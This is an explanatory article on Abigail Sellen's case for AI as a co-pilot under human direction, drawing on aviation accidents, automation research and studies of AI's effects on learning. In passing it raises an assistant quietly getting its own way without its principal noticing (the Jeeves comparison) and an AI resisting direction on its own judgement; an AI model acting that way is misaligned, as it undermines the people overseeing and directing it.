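# Abigail Sellen on human-centred AI and keeping people in control

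## Sellen's case for AI as a co-pilot under human direction

Abigail Sellen is a cognitive scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England, who studies how people use computers. She argues that artificial intelligence should work as a co-pilot, with skills and some initiative of its own, under a person who directs it, makes the important decisions and is responsible for the result. She wants to protect human agency, a person's capacity to set goals, make decisions and act on them. The spread of AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, makes this harder because users do less of the work themselves and have more to check. Sellen focuses on the person and how the work is arranged, while researchers in AI alignment ask how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including when nobody is checking.

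Sellen's case draws on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, and human factors engineering, the study of how people operate complex, often safety-critical machines such as aircraft. The two fields have developed largely separately, and much of what Sellen says about AI comes from bringing them back together.

### From human error to AI

Sellen has a psychology degree and a master's in industrial engineering from the University of Toronto. She earned a doctorate in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, under Don Norman, the psychologist who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. She recalled on Microsoft Research's *Ideas* podcast on 23 May 2024 that engineers at that time designed computers for other engineers, and that a user could delete every file with one short command. Norman's group thought designers could start instead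 with how people act and what they want, which was then a radical idea. Her 1990 thesis, which Wikipedia's article on her lists as *Mechanisms of human error and human error detection*, examined how people make mistakes and notice them.

In the same years, another group of psychologists around her, including David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, was using neural networks to model memory and learning. Their work produced the back-propagation algorithm, a method of training such networks that led to today's AI. Sellen was excited by the psychology but not the AI. She told the podcast's host, Gretchen Huizinga, that for many years she thought the dream of AI was "outrageous", and she now considers herself a former sceptic.

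After a postdoctoral post in Toronto, where she joined a team building an early video-telepresence system, Sellen worked for Xerox in Cambridge and Hewlett-Packard in Bristol. She joined Microsoft in June 2004. Microsoft Research's page *Abigail Sellen* now lists her as Vice President and Distinguished Scientist, though older biographies list her as deputy director of the Cambridge laboratory.

*The Myth of the Paperless Office*, Sellen's best-known book, written with the sociologist Richard Harper, helps explain her approach to AI. Sellen and Harper asked what purposes paper served before anyone took it away. A document left on a colleague's desk, for example, shows everyone else in the room who has it now. A digital replacement has to provide that information too, though it can do so differently. Sellen recalls the problems in air traffic control when digital systems replaced the controllers'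 paper flight strips. She expects similar trouble wherever managers push AI into a job without knowing what the workers contribute to it and what they get out of it.

Sellen favoured partnership between people and AI before the current chatbots appeared. In an interview with the computing society ACM (2017), she said that AI should augment people's abilities and not compete with them, and that more intelligent systems also had to become more intelligible. She gave an example in a lecture at Lancaster University, according to Goldsworthy's notes in *Symbiotic Design*. Microsoft and the drug company Novartis were building a camera system, Assess MS, to grade the severity of multiple sclerosis more finely and consistently than the existing scale, which relied on neurologists' subjective ratings. The team tried heatmaps and other displays of the machine's data, but the neurologists most wanted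 the original videos, with the rest as aids to their own diagnosis. In Sellen's division of labour, the machine judged similar cases alike, and a person handled cases nobody had planned for, such as a patient with one arm.

### The co-pilot and the pilot

Sellen and her colleague Eric Horvitz set out the position in full in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay they wrote in 2023 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2024. They begin with vocabulary, because words such as "bot", "agent" and "co-pilot" shape how people see a system and what they expect from it. "Co-pilot", on their account, suggests a partner that:

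- works under human direction and oversight;
- converses fluently enough for complicated exchanges;
- can have some agency, and some motivation of its own, in working towards shared goals;
- tackles a broad range of problems, with a defined set of skills that supplement and complement the pilot's;
- backs the pilot up, by helping to watch the situation and taking over tasks when needed.

They rank the first property above the others: "the co-pilot is not the pilot." The pilot makes the critical decisions, hands tasks to the co-pilot and takes them back, and has final responsibility for the flight. The co-pilot knows something about the current task, but the pilot is supposed to understand the whole situation.

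Sellen has described AI as more a "collaborative copilot than a mere tool". When Huizinga quoted the phrase to her, she answered that AI differs from earlier technology partly because it "has agency", meaning that it can take initiative and do things on a person's behalf. Sellen and Horvitz still want a clear hierarchy with the human in charge, even though they accept that a machine may predict or diagnose more accurately than the person overseeing it. They argue that somebody has to be accountable for the decision, make sure that it rests on the best information, and consider its consequences outside the narrow conditions of the task. They do not ask for a person to approve every step, and they allow much lighter oversight where the stakes are low and the system's behaviour is well understood.

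This position is contestable because, if the machine is the better diagnostician, a human veto will sometimes make the diagnosis worse. The hospital then gives up some accuracy to keep a person accountable. Sellen and Horvitz also cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who has pointed out that people take most of the blame when a badly designed automated system fails. Final responsibility is fair to the pilot only if the pilot can see what is going on and do something about it. The fifth property, that a co-pilot takes over when needed, is also a problem here. Under the essay's ranking the pilot decides when that is, which is little help if the pilot has lost track of what is going on.

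Sellen and Horvitz work for Microsoft, which sells products named Copilot, so the metaphor they defend is also their employer's brand. Huizinga remarked in the interview that the word eases people's fear of AI as the pilot. A product can be named Copilot and still have few of the five properties.

### A butler and an ox

Sellen does not think one metaphor will fit every use, and in the podcast interview she tried out others. The first was Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories. Jeeves knows when his employer, Bertie Wooster, has a hangover, and has a tonic and a warm bath ready. He also knows which decisions to leave to Wooster and when to get out of the way. Sellen doubts that designers will ever get this exactly right, but people can correct a system they can talk to, as Wooster can train Jeeves. The comparison is slightly risky, because in the stories Jeeves is much cleverer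 than Wooster and regularly gets his own way without Wooster noticing, which is the kind of failure Sellen wants to prevent.

She also compared computers to working animals. The partnership between a farmer and a ploughing ox depends on the ox being stronger. Dogs can sniff out drugs and ferrets can thread cables through pipes, and nobody needs to ask whether they are smarter than people. Sellen calls these animals "differently intelligent" and thinks of computers in the same way. She therefore prefers "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which to her implies that there is a single kind of intelligence, the human kind, and that engineers are trying to imitate it.

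Sellen worries that a machine that talks like a human can lead users to think it is one, and she gives the example of bots on dating sites. She believes these machines have no inner life, so designers should be careful about letting AI characters express thoughts and feelings that suggest they have one. She makes an exception for entertainment, where people may want to be deceived and know that it is happening.

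### Tool, co-pilot or better cockpit

Sellen and Horvitz cite Ben Shneiderman, who founded the University of Maryland's laboratory for human-computer interaction, for the view that AI should remain a tool. In *Human-Centered AI*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Shneiderman (2022) defended this view by arguing that only humans are legally and morally liable, and that robots "are simply not people", a line he took from the philosopher Margaret Boden. He offered designers other models. A "supertool" is something like spelling correction or digital camera controls. A "tele-bot" is a machine that a person operates remotely, such as a Mars rover or the da Vinci surgical system, where the surgeon performs the operation from a console. He also included control centres, and "active appliances" such as dishwashers and heart pacemakers.

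Shneiderman came to see automation and human control as compatible. In the first edition of his textbook, in 1986, he treated more of one as meaning less of the other. By the sixth edition, in 2016, he wanted designers to increase automation while ensuring human control. His later framework puts the two on separate axes, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. For example, a camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer still chooses the picture.

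Sellen could accept nearly all of that. She and Shneiderman agree on who is responsible, and both want strong human control, but they disagree about systems that take initiative. Calling an AI agent a tool settles who is liable for it but describes its behaviour poorly, and a user who expects it to wait for instructions like a camera will be unprepared when it acts. Shneiderman's own list includes the pacemaker, which also works without anyone directing it from moment to moment. The word "co-pilot" better conveys that a system can take initiative, but it can mislead users about responsibility. A human co-pilot has professional duties and can lose a licence, so the comparison may tempt a user to think that the machine carries some of the responsibility too.

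Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, the company's research centre in California, made a more radical objection thirty years before the essay. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) argued against both the co-pilot and the butler as models for computers. His example was a pilot in danger of a collision. A computer built as a co-pilot would call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred to build a better aeroplane, with a cockpit that always keeps the pilot aware of the surrounding airspace in the background, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall. Expertise in such a cockpit has no single location, and the pilot has nobody to talk to. He thought the best computer is invisible in use, as a pencil is to someone writing.

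Weiser was also morally suspicious of the assistant. He warned that the perfect, all-powerful slave was an old fantasy and an appeal to "ancient prejudice". In a separate essay, *The World is not a Desktop*, he doubted that a human being was even a good model, because people misunderstand each other so much and need so much effort to work together smoothly. But he conceded that a good butler is also invisible, that people want a butler, and that an agent is the better model for jobs such as filtering information.

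Geoffrey Litt (2025), a software researcher, revived the argument for the age of chatbots in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*. His model was the head-up display, a transparent screen that overlays the horizon and altitude on the pilot's view. Litt can ask an AI agent to fix a fault in a program, but he has sometimes found it more powerful to have the AI build a custom display of what the program is doing, because he then understands the program better and spots problems he was not looking for. He still thinks automation is sometimes the better choice. Pilots leave straight and level flight to the autopilot, but they want good instruments in an emergency, such as when a bird strike has disabled the engines.

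Shneiderman counts the spellchecker as a supertool and Litt as a head-up display, while Sellen and Horvitz cite it as a machine that monitors a person's work and offers help unobtrusively. The labels therefore matter less than whether the person is still doing the work. When the person is, as in writing or flying by hand, Weiser and Litt have the stronger case, because a display informs the pilot's judgement while a spoken command partly replaces it. They offer much less guidance on work that the person has handed over. A lawyer who has sent an agent to read ten thousand documents needs to know what it may decide alone and when it must check back, which the co-pilot metaphor at least addresses.

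### The Royal Society and the role of the scientist

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected Sellen a Fellow in 2021. The Society's *Professor Abigail Sellen FRS* lists her on its Human Transformation committee from November 2019 to November 2025 and its computer sciences committee from November 2021 to October 2024. In July 2026 she was on a working group on science and the economy. From July 2023 to May 2024 she belonged to the nine-member group, led by the engineer Alison Noble, that guided the Royal Society's report *Science in the age of AI* (2024), to which more than 100 scientists contributed. The Royal Society notes that the group's members acted as individuals, not as representatives. The report's conclusions are the group's, not Sellen's.

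The group's recommendations fit Sellen's approach. In the Royal Society's *Recommendations*, the group asked for AI tools that scientists outside the field can understand, so that they can be "co-designers" and not passive users. It also wanted every scientist trained to recognise when a complex and opaque technique could undermine a result. The Royal Society's *Executive summary* warns that incentives may push researchers to be "good at AI" at the expense of being good at science. The group left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, so its advice assumes that a scientist is still in charge of the research. Noble (2026) has since gone further, writing in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that scientists who adopt AI have been redefining the role of the human scientist.

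Finally, the group recommended that scientific communities build the capacity to oversee the AI systems they use. The group thought they did not have this capacity yet, because scientists' knowledge of AI varies widely, they lack a standard method for assessing a system's ethical impact, and the companies that sell the models disclose too little for outsiders to check them properly.

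## How automation weakens human control, and the design rules that follow

Psychologists were writing about how hard it is to oversee a capable machine decades before chatbots. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz begin their warnings with Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role by automating everything they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate. Most of the job is watching the machine and taking over if it goes wrong.

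Bainbridge thought these tasks were harder than they looked. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so he needs more skill than average but has had less practice. She thought monitoring was worse, and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks him to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and does it faster, he cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only decide whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had found inadequate.

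Sellen and Horvitz think the same thing can happen to anyone who supervises an AI system. They discuss failures of vigilance, takeover and trust, along with de-skilling, which means losing an ability through lack of practice.

### Watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours and recorded how many signals they caught. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter mainly about tank crews.

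Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". Mackworth's results were milder than that, showing a 10% drop, though even this matters if it means missing a submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that watchers often see as well as before but become more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. In some experiments with complicated displays, the decline almost disappeared, though people still missed signals.

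People catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and this finding is more worrying for AI. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the person reviewing its work may get worse at catching those that remain.

Bainbridge found a problem with each of the obvious fixes. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A manager can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificial failures give the operator something to find, but he then stops trusting the machine.

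Sellen and Horvitz would change the person's job instead. They want designers to be cautious about how much an AI does before it brings a person in, and they suggest letting the AI monitor the person where that makes more sense, as a spellchecker does. Some human factors specialists proposed the same arrangement for pilots when autopilots were introduced. Software can monitor without getting bored, but the person still has to do the work, so this arrangement gives up much of the saving in labour that makes AI agents attractive.

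For agents, the limit on unsupervised work is more relevant but harder to apply. Butler, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *New Future of Work Report 2025*, a Microsoft report that Sellen co-edited, say that an overseer needs to understand both the system and the subject, and to see what the system is doing. They add that the volume, complexity and speed of the information make meaningful oversight "tremendously difficult", whether people watch live or audit afterwards. Sellen and Horvitz give no figure for how much unsupervised work is too much. The limit presumably depends on how much a person can take in at each stop. An agent that pauses every hour and presents 400 changes for approval follows the rule, but most users will approve the changes without checking them.

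### Taking over in an emergency

Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system does not have that time and acts on very little information. Sellen and Horvitz cite studies that found a similar problem in drivers, who took longer to respond to hazards when using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic.

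Their main example is China Airlines Flight 006, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, north-west of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power.

1. The remaining engines pushed unevenly and turned the aircraft to the right. The best correction was with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move.
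2. The autopilot used the controls on the wings instead, and turned the control wheel further and further to the left. At first this kept the aircraft nearly level, so the captain's instruments showed little wrong except a falling speed.
3. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds the captain left the autopilot on and concentrated on the engine and the speed. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot could no longer hold it level.
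4. The captain switched the autopilot off so that he could lower the nose faster by hand. By then the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right, and he had not noticed.
5. The aircraft went out of control and fell into cloud, where the crew could not tell which way up they were. The captain recovered at 9,500 feet, after a fall of more than 30,000 feet.

All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot, which his training manual instructed him to disengage, as a contributing factor. But the investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, by correcting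 for it until it no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to "fail obviously".

Sellen and Horvitz's rules on intelligibility address the same fault. Designers should make clear what a system can do, show users what it is doing, alert them to problems in time and explain how to step in. Under these rules, the crew of Flight 006 might have been warned that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control to the left and could not use the rudder.

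*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back, so more alarms would not necessarily have helped. Two pilots were also moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

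The two sticks show why Sellen and Horvitz also want a clear hierarchy of control. A person taking over has to know who or what is in control at that moment, and so does a user who starts correcting a document while an AI agent is still rewriting it.

### Accepting output without checking it

In early accidents involving autopilots, pilots accepted the system's output blindly or failed to act because it had not alerted them. Researchers call this automation bias. To counter it, Sellen and Horvitz propose appropriate trust, which means relying on a system to the degree that it is reliable for the task. They suggest showing new users both correct and incorrect output in tutorials, being open about a system's limits, and monitoring usage data for signs that people have stopped checking. They also want systems to show calibrated confidence, so that answers marked 70% confident are right about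 70% of the time.

A made-up example, not one of theirs, shows how this could help. Suppose an AI answers 200 questions and marks 150 answers as 98% sure and 50 as 70% sure. If those figures are accurate, the user should expect 18 errors, with 3 in the first group (2% of 150) and 15 in the second (30% of 50). A user who can recognise an error can catch about 15 of the 18 by checking only the 50 less certain answers, a quarter of the total.

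Now suppose that the first group is really only 90% right. It contains about 15 errors instead of 3, and they all pass unchecked. The user still catches the 15 errors in the doubtful group, as before, and so has no sign that anything is wrong. Checking 20 of the 150 at random would help. If the group is 90% right, the user will find at least one error about nine times in ten, compared with about one time in three if it is 98% right.

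Real users may not use the numbers so well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on how people and AI can oversee AI systems together, concludes from earlier experiments that numerical confidence and explanations do not reliably help people judge when to rely on AI, and can increase overreliance. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Sellen and Horvitz had called for research on both points, so their advice to display confidence was partly a hypothesis, and the evidence for it so far is weak.

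People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though this depended heavily on context. Sellen and Horvitz's goal of appropriate trust covers both mistakes, but nearly all their examples are of people trusting a machine too much. A designer who worked only from those examples could build a system whose users ignore good advice.

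How much to check also depends on how much harm an error could do. Three errors in 150 are harmless in film recommendations but might not be in drug doses. Sellen and Horvitz want users to control how closely they supervise an AI. They make an exception for low-stakes, well-understood work, provided the system follows what the user does or broader settings that the user controls. The exception is sensible, but it relies on users to judge when it applies. Bainbridge pointed out that people stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. They may then treat a task as low-stakes only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

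### A co-pilot that objects

People defer to senior colleagues as well as to machines. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on the runway at Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Sellen and Horvitz note that investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the KLM captain as a contributing factor. They conclude that deferring too much to either the pilot or the autopilot is dangerous.

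This conflicts with their own description of the co-pilot as "subservient to direction from the pilot", because at Tenerife a subservient crew was part of the danger. The obvious solution is an AI co-pilot that has a duty to tell users plainly when they are about to make a mistake, but leaves the decision to them.

But speaking up may not be enough. On China Airlines Flight 006, the first officer warned the captain that the speed was falling and the aircraft was banking to the right. The NTSB found that his monitoring was timely, but the captain still lost control. Sellen and Horvitz's rule about well-timed alerts is useful here, but they do not say how hard a co-pilot should press when the pilot carries on despite a warning, and users will learn to ignore an AI that objects to everything.

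In an Airbus flying under what the manufacturer calls Normal Law, Elish explains, the computer goes beyond objecting and overrides any pilot command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. She adds that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. Aviation therefore gives less support to a strict hierarchy than the co-pilot metaphor suggests. However, the Airbus computer applies limits that engineers fixed in advance, which is very different from an AI that resists direction on its own judgement.

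### When oversight makes results worse

The main objection to keeping a person in charge is that the person may make the result worse, as Sellen and Horvitz concede for some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Later evidence suggests the result can be substantially worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was stronger than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

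Two of the tasks they describe show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If so, human oversight works worst where the AI most outperforms people. Bainbridge described this kind of oversight as an impossible task, and Vaccaro and colleagues add quantitative evidence of the problem.

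Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. Still, this mostly new set of studies showed the same pattern as before.

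The team also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though this analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division of labour was the cause. The finding fits Sellen and Horvitz's advice to give the machine a well-defined supporting role better than it fits having a person review everything the AI does.

Overseers can also worsen results by using good advice badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own.

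The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, however, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of error, which cancelled out. This strongly supports keeping doctors involved, but it is weaker support for putting one doctor in charge, since the gain came from pooling several opinions.

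Experiments like these also use fixed tasks with known answers, so they miss some of what people contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that engineers are wrong to treat human variability as a liability to control, because most of their own solutions would fail without it. Sellen and Horvitz make a similar point when they ask the human to consider the "complexities of the open world". An experiment on hotel reviews cannot measure how well people handle cases that nobody planned for. Until researchers measure that ability, defenders of oversight can hardly call it a proven benefit.

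### Who takes the blame

Sellen and Horvitz's other defence, accountability, does not depend on accuracy. But a person can be accountable on paper and have very little control.

Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

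Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge the operators relied on misled them. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Critics of human oversight could use this case too, because the operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working. Early headlines blamed human error, and it emerged only later that managers had cut corners on testing the valves.

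The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is closer to today's AI. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency, a job that Mackworth and Bainbridge had said people do badly. Video showed her glancing down shortly before the impact. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charging the driver.

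Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported it, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Even so, her cases seriously weaken the accountability defence, which depends on a person having the information, time and authority to change the outcome.

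Sellen and Horvitz's rules on involvement and intelligibility are supposed to provide some of that. A company that adopts the hierarchy rule but skips the others, which are more expensive, will gain little beyond a person to blame. Even the full set may not be enough for fast-moving agents, given how difficult Butler and colleagues found meaningful oversight.

In such cases, it is better to hold the people who chose and designed the system responsible, rather than the last person to click "approve". Bainbridge reached a similar view about failures that unfold within seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

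A hospital could apply the same standard to an AI that reads scans. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) offers a statistical method for comparing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. If the AI does better without a doctor's veto, the hospital can remove the veto and take responsibility for the results itself.

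## What using AI does to people's skills and thinking

If a hospital removes the doctor's veto over an AI that reads scans, few of its doctors may still be able to read a scan well some years later. Bainbridge warned of this kind of de-skilling in industrial plants, where operators lost mental skills as well as manual ones. Sellen thinks generative AI could spread the problem much further, because it takes over work that people learn from doing.

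### Thinking by making things

When someone uses generative AI to produce a report, a slide deck or a picture, the AI makes it, and the person tells it what to make and judges the result. Sellen said in the 2024 Microsoft Research interview that this worries her because many people work out what they think by writing or making something, so they may understand a subject less well if they skip that step. They may then be worse at judging what the AI gives them, since someone with a shallow grasp of a subject is unlikely to notice that a report on it is shallow.

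Pilots who rely on the autopilot forget key skills, so airlines have trained them in simulators for decades. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* adds that instructors routinely inject faults into the simulated flight, because pilots have to practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Most office work has no equivalent to this training. To keep its lawyers in practice, a law firm that handed its drafting to an AI would have to pay them to draft contracts that no client needed.

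Sellen also compares AI to the calculator. When calculators arrived, critics feared that children would no longer be able to do mathematics. She points out that schools still teach mathematics because people need to know whether the machine's answer is in the right range. Someone who types 48 × 21 and gets 10,080 can catch the mistake by knowing that 50 × 20 is 1,000.

Sellen says nobody yet knows what the equivalent basics are for generative AI. They may be hard to separate from the skill itself. Estimating the product of two numbers is much easier than calculating it, but judging whether a legal argument holds up takes much of the knowledge needed to write one.

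Sellen complained in 2024 that most research measured how fast people worked with AI and how good the output was, and that far less studied the people themselves. She does not claim that AI will necessarily damage people's thinking. Her teams contribute to AI, Cognition, and the Economy (AICE), a Microsoft initiative on how generative AI affects human thinking, organisations and the economy. One of its projects was an experiment in English schools.

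### Taking notes or asking a chatbot

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2025), by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues including Sellen, compared two ways of learning from a text. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools between March and July 2024, and analysed results from 344.

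Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, every pupil used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without AI, and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers assigned pupils to these two groups at random and did not tell them that a test would follow. Three days later, the pupils answered questions on both passages.

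| Average score (maximum) | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the passage (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils did better with notes than with the chatbot on all three measures, with small to moderate standardised effects of 0.44 for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less. The effects were 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for comprehension, both only just statistically significant, with no detectable effect on free recall.

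Copying may explain part of this. For about a quarter of the pupils with both tools, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's output. About one in six had copied almost everything. This fits Sellen's account, because pupils who paste their notes skip the work of choosing what matters and putting it into words.

The pupils' preferences did not match their results. In the first group, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning. In the second group, half preferred the combination and 16% the chatbot alone. A company that relied on user ratings could easily misjudge whether its AI helped people learn.

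The experiment does not show that the chatbot harmed learning. The researchers had no group that only read the passage, so pupils may have learned more with the chatbot than they would have from reading alone. About half of the pupils often or always took notes when studying, while only about 15% used AI that often, so the experiment compared the chatbot with a more familiar method. The tests also covered only the passages, whereas the most common type of prompt was a request for explanation or background beyond them. For example, one pupil asked why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela, and knowing the answer would have earned few or no marks.

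Pupils wrote 4,929 prompts but questioned the chatbot's trustworthiness in only six. This finding is more troubling for Sellen's hope that people will judge AI output critically.

### The work of directing an AI

Two other papers that Sellen co-authored examine the jobs AI leaves to the user. Both review earlier research and report no new experiment.

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2023) compare the user with a manager who delegates to a team. A manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks, decide what to delegate and judge the results. This takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking.

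Their framework covers three points at which AI demands it, and an email to a senior colleague can illustrate each:

1. **Prompting.** A person writing by hand adopts a suitable tone without thinking about it. A person using AI has to realise that tone matters and ask for it. If the draft is poor, the user has to work out whether the prompt was vague, the AI is bad at the task or the result was simply unlucky.
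2. **Evaluating.** The user has to judge the draft, which requires an accurate sense of their own competence. In a chess experiment that the paper cites, people's confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on an AI's advice, and their confidence in the AI did not. That AI was not generative, and the authors found no equivalent research on generative AI.
3. **Choosing whether to use AI.** The user has to decide if the AI is worth using for this email at all, and change habits if it is not.

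The framework complicates Sellen's worry, because specifying what to make is also a form of thinking. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that having to spell out their goals might train people to understand them better. They propose that AI systems should help users plan and evaluate their own work. They also want systems to explain themselves and be easy to customise, so that users have less to work out. The two remedies can conflict, because a system that works out the user's goal takes away the user's practice in stating it.

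The other review, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, borrows from Bainbridge's title to explain why people sometimes lose time by using AI. It gives four causes:

- People move from producing work to evaluating it. One programmer was slower to see errors in generated code because he or she understood it less well than code written by hand.
- AI adds tasks, such as writing prompts and adapting output, and can remove useful information. Programmers who ask an AI miss the competing answers and discussion on a question-and-answer website.
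- Suggestions interrupt people. An experienced programmer who already knew what to write stopped to see whether the AI had thought of something better.
- Easy tasks get easier and hard tasks get harder. Autopilots did this to pilots, reducing their work in level flight and adding to it during landing, when they had to reprogram the system.

The first cause is close to Sellen's own argument, but much of the evidence comes from programmers using early versions of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In one comparison, they failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Coding systems have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to productivity now. But it is still difficult for programmers to understand code they didn't write, and the problem may be growing because newer systems write far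 more of it.

### What students and workers report

*The New Calculator?* (Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), which Sellen co-authored, is based on interviews with 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and February 2024, when universities were still deciding what AI use to allow.

Sixteen students used AI to summarise material and 15 used it to structure their work, for example by getting an essay outline. Nine students worried that overusing it would weaken their skills, most often critical thinking, and nine of the educators saw the same risk. But 12 students said AI helped them engage more deeply with what they were studying. Some engaged more deeply because they did not trust it. One student would question the AI about a paper, then check the original, and thought the extra work led to a more thorough understanding.

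Several students had reached Sellen's point about calculators on their own. Six said they needed to know a subject before they could rely on AI in it, and a law student said she would distrust its answers on mathematics or computing because she did not know those fields.

Students mostly had to make up their own rules. Seventeen found their university's guidance unclear, and those who knew of it mainly remembered warnings about plagiarism. One educator instead allowed ChatGPT for essays but required students to add 200 words on how they had used it and what problems they had run into.

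The interviewees were volunteers who were probably more interested in AI than most, and 21 of the 26 students were in the humanities. Their accounts are useful evidence of habits and fears, but they don't measure any loss of skill.

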